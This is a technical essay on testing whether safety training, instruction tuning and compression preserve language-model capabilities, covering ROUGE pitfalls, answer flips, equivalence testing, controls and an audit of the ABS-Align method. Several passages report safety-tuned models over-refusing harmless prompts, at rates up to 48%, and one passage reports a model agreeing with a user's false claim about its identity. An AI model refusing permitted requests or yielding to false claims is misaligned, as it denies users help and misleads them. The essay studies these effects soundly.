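A result is harder to interpret when the open-ended measure is itself questionable. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) used DPO to make four instruction-tuned models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They paired each model's own unsafe replies with safe replies to the same requests from the Egida dataset, then trained the model to prefer the safe ones.

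They checked for side effects with two measures. The first was the average score on the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, which they treat as closed-ended. The second was MMLU-Generative, in which the model is given an MMLU question with its options and writes a reply. ROUGE then measures the word overlap between that reply and the text of the correct option.

The table gives the results for three of the models. The Qwen figures come from the model cards *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO* and *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO*.

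| Model | Successful attacks | Leaderboard average | ROUGE on MMLU-Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.4% → 0.9% | 57.5% → 57.7% | 0.726 → 0.038 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.5% → 12.5% | 61.8% → 62.0% | 0.771 → 0.768 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.1% → 32.2% | 48.8% → 48.8% | 0.331 → 0.296 |

One interpretation is that the training badly damaged Llama's ability to give useful answers, and the closed-ended benchmarks did not detect it. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues link the fall to excessive refusals. After training on close to 4,000 examples, Llama 70B refused more than 20% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful. They believe the model's knowledge is intact, which could be true even though its users got fewer answers.

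On the other reading, the model still gave the right answers but phrased them differently. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues warn that ROUGE is sensitive to changes in style. If a reply of n words contains all k words of the right option, the usual form of the score is

ROUGE = 2k / (n + k)

The reply "Canberra" would score 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would score 2/7, or about 0.29, although it is just as correct.

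By a rough calculation, Llama would have had to refuse about 95% of the exam questions for refusals alone to lower its score from 0.726 to 0.038. That seems unlikely, since it refused only about a fifth of the prompts designed to provoke refusals. If longer replies were the only cause, and the original replies contained only the chosen option, the new replies would have had to be nearly 40 times as long as the right option. For a five-word option, that is fewer than 200 words, an ordinary length for a chat reply.

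The Qwen results also suggest that ROUGE reflects more than knowledge. Before the safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model's ROUGE score was less than half the 72-billion-parameter model's, although its leaderboard average was only 13 points lower.

A change of style, perhaps with some refusals, therefore more likely explains most of the fall, but the scores can't rule out damage to the model's writing. Reading a sample of the replies, or grading them by answer matching, could settle the question. Even if those checks confirmed the low score, it wouldn't show that the model had lost the ability to produce answers without seeing the options, because MMLU-Generative includes them in the prompt.

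Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained two of the models more heavily, on as many as 100,000 examples, and the effects differed. Llama 3.1 8B again did much worse on MMLU-Generative, while its leaderboard average stayed fairly stable. Qwen 2.5 72B's leaderboard average fell by about 10% with the largest dataset, though its refusal rate stayed steady. A closed-ended average can therefore detect some kinds of damage, even if it misses others.

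### Why correlation across models is not enough

One could argue that multiple-choice tests don't need to cover every capability. Models that do well on MMLU also tend to write better code and follow instructions more reliably, so a stable MMLU score might be evidence that those abilities are stable too.

When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models the same preparation for each test, the models' rankings on different benchmarks agreed fairly well. But the models varied widely in size and training data. Larger models trained on more data tend to be better at almost everything, which is the main reason the rankings agree. Post-training changes one model while its size and pretraining stay fixed, so that reason doesn't apply.

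A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a model's multiple-choice score M and its writing score W both depend on a general ability G, plus something specific to each:

M = G + u

W = G + v

Suppose that across models G has a standard deviation of 15 points, while u and v are independent and have standard deviations of 4. The correlation between M and W is then

15² / (15² + 4²) = 225 / 241 ≈ 0.93

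Most researchers would consider this excellent evidence that the two tests measure much the same thing. But if post-training lowers v by 8 points in one model and leaves G and u unchanged, that model's writing score falls by 8 points while its multiple-choice score stays the same.

The high correlation between M and W wouldn't help us detect the loss afterwards either. Predicting W from M across these models would give a typical error of about 5.6 points, so a model whose W was 8 points lower than predicted would look somewhat unusual but not alarming.

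CapTrack examined whether changes in different measures go together by correlating each pair across models, domains and training methods. The median absolute correlation was only 0.21. For 67% of the pairs, the absolute correlation was below 0.3, and only 5% were highly correlated. Many of the stronger correlations were between similar behaviours, such as the length of replies and their formatting.

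Measurement noise probably makes these correlations look weaker than they are. If half the variation in each measured change were noise, a true correlation of 0.42 would appear as 0.21. Even a correlation of 0.42 would leave more than 80% of the variation unexplained, which is too much for an evaluator to infer one change from another with any confidence.

The defence is more convincing for general damage. If a training run used far too high a learning rate and harmed the whole network, G would fall and the multiple-choice score would probably fall with it. A stable score is therefore reasonable evidence against a broad collapse, but much weaker evidence against a specific loss in writing, recall or another language.

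## Stable averages, changed answers and statistical power

A multiple-choice score can also fail to reflect losses on questions the test does cover. The third premise of the retention argument is that a loss large enough to matter would have changed the score. This premise fails if gains on other questions offset the loss, or if the test has too few questions to distinguish a real change from chance.

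Comparing two checkpoints question by question shows how much the gains and losses offset each other. Let L be the share of questions that a model got right before post-training and wrong afterwards, and G the share that it got wrong before and right afterwards. Each of these questions is a flip. Then

change in accuracy = G − L

flip rate = G + L

If a model goes from right to wrong on 8% of the questions and from wrong to right on 7%, its score falls by only one percentage point, although its result changed on 15% of the questions.

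How much the lost 8% matters depends on whether the questions test separate facts or a single skill. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that facts aren't interchangeable, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. The average is a better guide to a single skill, such as adding fractions, where it matters little which sums the model gets right.

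### Flips in compressed models

Much of the evidence on flips comes from models compressed by storing their weights less precisely, which saves memory. Compression is meant to leave a model's behaviour unchanged. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared original models with compressed versions on seven benchmarks, including MMLU. Accuracy stayed within about two points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

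The gains and losses nearly balance, which seems odd because, with four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, this gap averaged 0.758 when Llama 2 70B Chat was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changed its wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

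Many flips therefore happen on questions where the model was undecided, and some happen without any change to the model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice on 25,282 questions with identical settings and no deliberate randomness. Rounding errors still flipped 1.3% of the results. Changing the hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%.

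Kübler and colleagues also tested two compressed set-ups of this model with similar flip rates. One flipped 8.7% of the results with no detectable loss of accuracy, while the other flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. They conclude that evaluators should look for an imbalance between losses and gains, because a high flip rate alone doesn't show that a model got worse.

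Dutta and colleagues take flips more seriously because compressed models with nearly unchanged accuracy wrote worse replies. On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to grade open-ended conversations, Llama 2 70B Chat's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of ten after 4-bit compression. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, and some smaller models scored higher after compression, so this evidence is suggestive at best. A high flip rate is a good reason to test a model further, but it doesn't measure how much compression has damaged the model.

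*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but 128 of these contained flips.

### Correcting flips for guesses

Post-training aims to change a model, so flips are harder to interpret there. Some come from lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. A guess is right with probability 1/k, so there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. If the model's accuracy is a, the share of questions that it gets right by luck is

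x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

A false loss occurs when a lucky guess before post-training becomes a wrong answer afterwards. Harmon and colleagues treat the two events as independent and multiply their probabilities. With accuracy a₀ before and a₁ after, this gives

chance losses = [(1 − a₀) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a₁)

They subtract this from the raw share of lost answers and set negative results to zero. The formula for chance gains gives the same amount.

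The paper's worked example contains an arithmetic error. In it, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and raw forgetting is 10%. The formula gives chance losses of (0.20 / 3) × 0.30 = 0.02, so corrected forgetting should be 8%, but the paper gives about 6%.

The formula's assumptions are a bigger problem. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test twice, with no change in its knowledge. Under the know-or-guess assumption, it guesses on 26.7% of the questions and gets 6.7% of all questions right by luck. Fresh guesses the second time would get three quarters of those lucky answers wrong, a false loss of 5%. The formula gives only 1.3% because it uses the model's overall error rate of 20% instead of the 75% error rate of a guess.

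Letter bias breaks the assumptions that guesses are uniform and independent. If an unchanged model always guesses B, it repeats its guesses and has no false losses. If post-training shifts its preferred letter from A to B, as seems to have happened with Llama 2 7B, it gets wrong every question it had correctly guessed as A. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, those are 6.7% of the questions. False losses could therefore range from 0% to 6.7%, but the formula always subtracts 1.3%.

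Guessing can also hide real losses, because a model that forgets an answer still has a one-in-four chance of picking it. In the paper's example, the know-or-guess assumption implies that the share of answers the model knew fell from 73.3% to 60%, a loss of at least 13.3 points. This is larger than both the raw and the corrected figures. The corrected figures are best treated as rough estimates.

### Gains and losses at each training stage

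Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks that they divided into close to 100 subjects. The table shows some of their overall results as percentages of questions, after the chance correction.

| Training stage | Model after training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
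| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Instruction tuning of a code model | Qwen2.5 Coder 14B Instruct | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning training of a tuned model, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
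| Reasoning training of a tuned model, much data | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning training of a tuned model, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Further pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate losses and brought few gains elsewhere. Instruction tuning also caused low to moderate losses, though larger models tended to lose less, and it brought substantial gains in mathematics. Training base models to reason usually caused similar losses and brought larger gains. When the starting model was already instruction-tuned, a small amount of reasoning data changed little, and larger amounts had no consistent effect. Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting overall than earlier research on sequential training suggested.

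They didn't separate supervised training from reinforcement learning. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) did compare training methods in the CapTrack study. Besides the smaller declines with DPO, they found that preference training could partly restore lost capabilities.

Llama 3.1 8B got much worse at particular tasks while its average held steady. Its overall gains and losses differ by only 0.6 points. In mathematics, it gained 19.3% and lost 7.3%, but in the culture category it gained 3.9% and lost 25.3%. That category contains only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, so the result doesn't show a general loss of cultural knowledge.

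The models in these studies wrote out their answers, usually after reasoning and with some randomness in the sampling, so the results are not evidence for or against likelihood scoring. Likelihood scores for the same checkpoints could have changed differently.

The evaluation method also changed between some checkpoints. Base models received worked examples and answered MMLU questions without reasoning, while their tuned versions reasoned first. Seven of the nine mathematics tasks come from MMLU, so letting the models reason probably produced some of the mathematics gain after instruction tuning. Some losses came from answer formats, such as giving a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can pick up elicitation failures.

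Random sampling also causes flips. When Kübler and colleagues added modest randomness to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, about 20% of its MMLU-Pro results flipped from run to run. Judging by INTELLECT-2's very low figures, this noise can be small for a strong model, but it could account for more of the flips in weaker ones.

### Paired intervals

Flips also determine how precisely a test measures the net change. Score each question −1 if the model lost the answer, +1 if it gained it, and 0 otherwise. The average is the change in accuracy, and its standard error over N questions is

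SE = √{[G + L − (G − L)²] / N}

This standard error is paired because both checkpoints answer the same questions. With 8% of answers lost, 7% gained and 1,000 questions, it is √(0.1499 / 1,000), or about 1.22 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the net change of −1 point, from −3.4 to +1.4. On the 14,042 questions of the full MMLU test, the same percentages give a standard error of 0.33 points and an interval of −1.6 to −0.4.

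*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons because they usually give a narrower interval from the same results. If the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 69% on 1,000 questions, treating the two scores as independent would give an interval of −5.0 to +3.0 percentage points. That calculation ignores that both checkpoints tend to get the same questions right or wrong.

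Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of δ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. When the change is small, V is nearly equal to the flip rate. With a flip rate of 15%, detecting a three-point change takes about 1,300 questions and detecting a one-point change about 11,800. As *evalci* (2026) notes, Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that many standard language test sets were too small for the effects that papers claimed.

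Sampling a model's answers adds variance that likelihood scoring doesn't have. An evaluator can reduce it by averaging several answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging answers and comparing models question by question cut the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

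The usual formula can still make the result look too certain. It assumes that the questions are independent, but some benchmarks include several questions about the same passage. On one such benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the MMLU standard error above were half its true size, the correct interval would be −2.3 to +0.3, and the loss would no longer be statistically significant.

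### Showing that a change is small

With 1,000 questions, the interval of −3.4 to +1.4 includes both zero and a three-point loss, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the model kept its capability. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant result is consistent both with equivalence and with a test too weak to detect a difference.

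To show equivalence, the evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest change that still counts as unimportant. With a margin of two points, the evaluator must rule out both a loss and a gain of two points or more. The standard method tests each possibility separately at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −2 and +2.

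| Number of questions | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a two-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.0 to +1.0 | Inconclusive |
| 14,042 | −1.6 to −0.4 | −1.5 to −0.5 | A real loss, but within the margin |

The test can show both that the score fell and that the fall was small. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but the differences stayed within the chosen margin of ten points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses equivalence tests because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect becomes significant.

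A retention test can be simpler because a gain usually isn't a concern. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) distinguishes equivalence from non-inferiority, which requires only that any loss be smaller than the margin. The full MMLU example would also pass a non-inferiority test, but the 1,000-question example would not.

The margin has to reflect how much loss would matter in practice, and two points of MMLU can be a lot. An average subject has 246 questions. If a model that got 80% of them right began getting them all wrong, its overall score would fall by only 1.4 points. It could still pass the equivalence test on all 14,042 questions if its other changed answers balanced out. A researcher who cares about individual subjects therefore needs to set margins for them too, and has far fewer questions with which to test each one.

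Showing equivalence can also take more questions than the size of the margin suggests. For a 15% flip rate and a two-point margin, Singh's planning formula gives about 2,300 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true change is zero. If the true change is a one-point loss, the formula gives about 9,300, because the test must distinguish a one-point loss from a two-point loss.

Published claims rarely meet this standard, at least for compressed models. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had set a numerical margin in advance. Among 1,398 older comparisons in the larger collection, 69% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points. Many of those comparisons used too few questions to establish either.

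### Questions that cannot show a loss

Even a large test can be insensitive if its questions are too hard or too easy. A model can't lose answers it never knew. Harmon and colleagues therefore report the largest loss possible under their guessing assumption:

maximum loss = (k × a₀ − 1) / (k − 1)

A model with 40% accuracy on a four-option test can lose at most 20%. For the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the maximum possible loss was 30.5% in mathematics and 64.6% in the liberal arts. Instruction tuning led to similar losses in the two subjects, 7.3% and 7.6%, but these were about 24% and 12% of the maximum.

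Very easy questions cause a ceiling effect, in which a model gets noticeably worse but still answers nearly everything correctly. If there is no guessing and post-training lowers the log-odds of a right answer, log[p / (1 − p)], by 0.5 on every question, accuracy falls from 60% to 47.6% on a harder test but only from 97% to 95.1% on an easier one. The noise in the scores is about three times smaller on the easier test, but the change is nearly seven times smaller, so it is harder to detect.

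Kübler and colleagues found that over ten runs with added randomness, the model was either always right or always wrong on 5,604 of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, so they suggest removing such questions when testing compressed models. Removing them cut the test almost in half, and the remaining questions included 86% and 89% of the flips in two compressed versions.

That shortcut is riskier for post-training, which can change confident answers as well as uncertain ones. If post-training erased a fact that the model had always recalled correctly, the filtered test would miss the loss because it would have no question about that fact.

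### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty that comes from a limited set of questions, and sometimes from sampled answers. It doesn't cover a bias in the scoring path. For a retention test,

measured change = true change + change in bias + random error

Adding questions reduces only the random error. Suppose post-training added two points to a model's score by making it better at handling lettered options, but its measured score fell by one point overall. Its loss of knowledge is then three points. The 95% interval from 1,000 questions, −3.4 to +1.4, includes that loss, but the interval from the full MMLU test, −1.6 to −0.4, does not. On the full test, the equivalence test would therefore lead us to conclude wrongly that the loss was smaller than two points.

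Reducing noise can introduce bias. When a model doesn't need to reason, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability of the right answer, which removes sampling noise and, in one example, cuts the variance by two thirds. But sharpening alone can raise that probability, as the calibration example showed. A larger test would measure this false gain more precisely, not remove it.

The bias can be far larger than the margin. Singh used two rules to extract answers from the same model replies to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other. More questions would narrow the interval around each figure, but an evaluator would have to read the replies to find out which figure was closer to the truth.

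## Designing a trustworthy test of capability retention

Adding questions can't remove a bias, so evaluators who want a trustworthy retention test have to check the measurement as well as the model. Researchers already use most of the necessary steps separately, some in neighbouring fields, but nobody appears to have published a retention test that combines them all.

### Setting the limit before seeing the scores

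The evaluator starts by writing down which capability the claim covers and how large a loss would matter. "General capabilities are intact" is too vague to test. A testable claim is "accuracy on school science questions, answered in writing, fell by less than two points." Setting the limit in advance prevents the evaluator from seeing a three-point drop and then deciding that three points is small.

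*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built mainly for Tamil, shows how writing down the acceptance rule in advance lets readers see when developers relax it. Before the pilot runs, the developers decided that a checkpoint would qualify only if its translation scores stayed within one point of an earlier checkpoint's, its tool-use score did not fall, and it passed probes of its identity and its handling of crises. No checkpoint qualified. The later ones failed a single identity question by agreeing with a user who falsely claimed that the model had earlier called itself Gemma. The developers waived that question and reported both the waiver and the failure.

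A limit can also be too strict for the size of the test. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which erases persona-related components from models' internal representations, checks for side effects on 60 questions and allows accuracy to fall by at most three percentage points. Each question is worth 1.7 points, so a net loss of two questions fails the check. An otherwise unchanged model with six answers flipped at random would have about a one-in-three chance of failing. Only one of five checkpoints met all five of the study's criteria, and noise could have contributed to the failures.

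The margin determines how many questions the test needs. If the true change is zero and the evaluator only has to rule out a loss, an 80% chance of success takes about

N = (1.64 + 0.84)² × flip rate / margin²

Singh applies this formula to compressed models, whose typical flip rate on MMLU is 14%. At that rate, a test needs 2,164 questions for a two-point margin and 8,656 for a one-point margin. Post-training often flips more answers. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, losses and gains totaled 22% even after a correction for guessing, so a two-point margin would need about 3,400 questions.

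Singh presents these figures as sample sizes for two-sided equivalence, but the formula gives an 80% chance of passing only one of the two one-sided tests. The chance of passing both is about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 39% more questions. With a flip rate of 15% and a two-point margin, an evaluator therefore needs about 2,300 questions to rule out a loss and 3,200 to show equivalence.

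### Checking the scoring path on each checkpoint

The evaluator next checks how answers are scored on both checkpoints. For likelihood scores, this means measuring M, the total probability of the answer letters. For written answers, the evaluator counts incomplete or unreadable replies and reads a sample of all replies.

Verma recommends choosing the length limit on a separate set of questions, by raising it until accuracy stops improving and almost no replies are incomplete. A generous limit adds few tokens when a model normally stops on its own. When he raised Qwen3-8B's limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on school mathematics problems, the average reply grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, and seven of 1,319 final answers changed.

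Both checkpoints should also run on the same software. Verma found that changing only the attention backend, the code that carries out one part of the model's calculations, altered the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Many of these alterations don't affect the final answer, but others add flips that have nothing to do with training.

A single prompt wording might suit one checkpoint better than another. Qian and colleagues got consistently informative scores for both their small and larger models by using several wordings and five worked examples. For a retention test, averaging over the wordings is safer than keeping the best score, because the best score favours the checkpoint whose scores vary more across wordings.

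Qian and colleagues also estimate noise from the scatter among a model's last five checkpoints. The same calculation would help here. If neighbouring checkpoints near the end of post-training differ by two points, a one-point change in the released checkpoint is weak evidence about the training method's effect.

### Comparing two checkpoints with two scoring methods

The evaluator then scores both checkpoints by likelihood and by written answers, on the same questions. Suppose the results are as follows.

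| Scoring method | Before post-training | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 62% | 55% | −7 |
| Written answer | 48% | 61% | +13 |

A researcher who used only likelihood scoring would report a loss, and one who used only written answers would report a gain. The two changes differ by 13 − (−7) = 20 points. This difference shows that the result depends on the scoring method, but it can't show which method is right. To see why, treat each score as the model's knowledge K plus a bias that belongs to the method, a for likelihood and b for written answers:

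change in likelihood score = ΔK + Δa = −7

change in written score = ΔK + Δb = +13

Subtracting the first line from the second gives Δb − Δa = 20. The change in knowledge has cancelled out, so the 20 points contain no information about it. At least three different explanations fit the same four scores:

| Change in knowledge | Change in likelihood bias | Change in written-answer bias |
|---|---|---|
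| 0 | −7 | +13 |
| +13 | −20 | 0 |
| −7 | 0 | +20 |

Training can change these biases. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) trains models on the same questions in several formats and concludes that they can be trained to cope with a change of format.

Choosing between the explanations requires other evidence. Suppose the software found no answer in 25% of the base model's replies but in only 2% of the post-trained model's. Among the replies with an answer, accuracy would then have gone from 64% (48/75) to 62% (61/98), so most of the apparent gain would have come from the model learning to finish with a readable answer. This calculation isn't conclusive, because the base model may have failed to answer mainly on the harder questions, but reading those replies would help to resolve this.

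Another check is to apply the same post-training to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, as *How2Everything* (2026) does in its tests of how well models write step-by-step instructions. If the training mainly taught a format, it should help a weak checkpoint about as much as a strong one.

A difference near zero is reassuring, but both scores could still be wrong. If both methods list lettered options, and post-training makes the model five points better at handling them, both biases rise by five points and the difference stays at zero. Tasks without options protect against this error.

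The difference also needs a confidence interval. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the change in the likelihood result from the change in the written result, then divides the standard deviation of these values by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. In the example, if 17% of the likelihood results and 33% of the written results flipped independently on 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, so chance couldn't explain a 20-point difference.

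### Equal help, open questions and calibration

Both checkpoints should get the same answer openings, worked examples or light training on unrelated subjects, so that an unfamiliar format isn't mistaken for lost knowledge. They must also answer the same questions, which allows a paired confidence interval for the difference in their scores.

The test should include tasks without answer options, chosen to match the claim being tested. For a claim about factual knowledge, the model should answer questions from memory, and for a claim about programming, it should write programs that the evaluator can run. Evaluators should report calibration separately, both before and after fitting a temperature to each checkpoint, so that readers don't mistake a change in confidence for a change in knowledge.

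### Positive controls

These precautions reduce errors, and controls can measure how many remain. A positive control is a model with a known, deliberately caused loss of capability. If a retention test passes such a model, it has missed the loss. Testing a series of controls with small, medium and large losses shows how large a loss must be for the test to detect it.

Removing layers from a network is one way to cause a loss of capability. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several instruction-tuned models, then fine-tuned the models to recover performance. They scored some benchmarks by likelihood and others by what the models wrote. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on Dolci, a general instruction dataset.

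| Benchmark | Scoring | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Likelihood | 102.7% |
| MMLU | Likelihood | 94.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Likelihood | 88.7% |
| HellaSwag | Likelihood | 79.3% |
| GSM8K, mathematics | Written | 46.9% |
| HumanEval+, programming | Written | 44.4% |
| MBPP+, programming | Written | 30.8% |

A likelihood-scored MMLU test would have shown a loss of about 6% of the original score in a model that had lost more than half its score on school mathematics. Percentage losses understate declines on multiple-choice tests, because a model that fell from 70% to pure guessing would still keep 36% of its score. The gap between the MMLU and mathematics losses is very large even allowing for this.

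The damaged models might have scored lower on written answers just because they wrote badly, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested arithmetic with single-token answers. Asked for the result of a sum such as (7 + 5) − 6, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the right digit the highest probability 96% of the time before pruning, 37% after pruning and 74% after recovery training. The arithmetic loss was therefore real, and it also appeared in a likelihood score, so the choice of task matters as much as the choice of scoring method.

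The number of missing layers doesn't determine the size of the loss. Other researchers pruned the same Llama model by the same rule but fine-tuned it on different data, and their version kept only 35.6% of the original's MMLU score, which is roughly the level of guessing. An evaluator therefore has to measure each control's loss independently, in more than one way, before using that control to judge a test.

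Data filtering gives a more specific control. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data, about 8% of documents in the strictest version, and trained an unfiltered model for comparison. An evaluator can treat the unfiltered model as "before" and the filtered one as "after". A good test should show a loss in that area of biology and almost none in history or law. The filtered model never learned the missing facts, so no prompt could elicit them. However, forgetting during post-training may look different from never having learned.

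The paper also shows why such a test needs care. Always picking the longest option scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, the original set of biology questions. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a version that scores each answer's text without listing the alternatives. The filtered models fell to chance on the answer-text version, but not all the way to chance on lettered questions.

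Evaluators can also use graded controls to convert a margin on one test into a margin on another. Suppose three controls lose 5, 10 and 20 points on open questions but only 1, 2 and 4 points on the letter score. A two-point margin on the letter score would then allow a ten-point loss on the open questions. The conversion holds only if post-training causes a similar kind of damage to that in the controls, so it is best to use more than one kind of control.

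### Negative controls

A negative control changes the format or style but not the capability, so any loss the test shows is a false alarm. In the cleanest version, the evaluator tests one checkpoint twice, with two harmless variations of the prompt, and treats the results as if they came from two models.

A second version of the control changes the weights slightly. The evaluator takes the base model's own answers to unrelated questions, rewrites them as full, polite sentences, and briefly fine-tunes the model on them. The new model should have the same knowledge but a different style. Because any training can do some damage, the evaluator needs to check for a real loss of capability before calling a failed control of this kind a false alarm.

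Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that a change in answer format can badly mislead a safety evaluation. They fine-tuned small chat models on tasks including ARC, where the correct reply is a single letter. Some of the models then answered safety questions with single letters too. Llama Guard 3, an automatic judge, classified many of Qwen3-4B's meaningless replies as harmful. The researchers found the problem by reading the outputs, and a format-only control would also have exposed it.

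Researchers in neighbouring fields already use negative controls. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), an audit of 263 released models, includes two cases with known answers to check that its scoring doesn't show effects where there are none. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* erased random components as well as persona-related ones. Erasing the random components also damaged Gemma 4 31B, so the researchers left that model out of their main count. They disclosed that they added this check after seeing the Gemma 4 results.

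A test can also be so strict that no model passes it. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of methods for steering models by changing their internal activity, includes cases that ought to pass, because failures mean little if passing is impossible. Three cases passed, but none of the three passed under a more conservative analysis. In a retention test, unchanged models can serve as the cases that ought to pass.

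A few controls give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If ten independent negative controls produce no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the true false-alarm rate is still 26%.

### An audit of ABS-Align

The retention claim for ABS-Align, a safety-training method from November 2026, shows what these steps would add. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) start with an instruction-tuned model and gradually switch off the neurons most involved in refusing harmful requests, while using DPO to teach the rest of the network to refuse. They then switch the neurons back on. Because the rest of the network has learned to refuse, an attacker can no longer disable refusals by removing a few neurons.

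They report large improvements in resistance to attacks and a "negligible effect" on general capabilities and instruction following. Their evidence for the negligible effect is the change in five benchmark scores, in percentage points.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00 | +9.14 | −1.50 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.67 | +14.26 | +3.00 | −0.37 | +2.32 |
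| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.60 | +13.78 | +1.03 | −3.15 | −2.02 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.09 | +11.75 | −0.79 | +0.69 | −1.18 |

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe the scores only as few-shot accuracy. They don't specify the evaluation software, scoring rule, chat format or number of examples.

The sizes of the reported changes partly indicate how each benchmark was scored. The standard ARC-Challenge test has 1,172 questions and the usual WinoGrande set has 1,267, and every change in those two columns corresponds to a whole number of questions. Those scores therefore look like ordinary accuracy, though the models could have answered by likelihood or in writing. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and three of its four gains don't correspond to a whole number of questions. For example, one reported gain is 9.14 points, but 74 questions would be 9.06 points and 75 would be 9.18. The TruthfulQA figure is therefore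 probably MC2, the share of probability assigned to the true answers.

If it is, the gains of 9 to 14 points are weak evidence that the models became more truthful. Sharpening can change MC2 without any change in knowledge, and training a model on refusals could make cautious wording more probable. An experiment with DPO alone would have helped separate these effects from those of the new method. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran one on Gemma but reported only the ARC and WinoGrande scores.

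Llama 3 8B answered 43 fewer ARC questions correctly. That drop is statistically significant unless more than about 41% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, or 17% after a strict correction for the table's 20 comparisons. If the researchers used the full MMLU test, Llama 3.2 3B answered about 440 fewer questions correctly, and chance couldn't explain that drop, however many answers flipped. If losses of up to two points were acceptable, four of the 16 changes outside TruthfulQA would be losses beyond that margin, and only Qwen3 would stay within it on every benchmark.

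The paper's comparison with other safety methods gives another reason for caution. One of them, Deep Refusal, raised Llama 3 8B's HellaSwag score from 64.92% to 72.59% and its WinoGrande score from 64.33% to 69.38%. Refusal training is unlikely to improve a model's common sense that much. It may have changed how the model ranks answer texts, or brought out ability that the original chat model didn't show. Although its multiple-choice scores rose, the model became less helpful on a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, refusing 48% of them, up from 5%.

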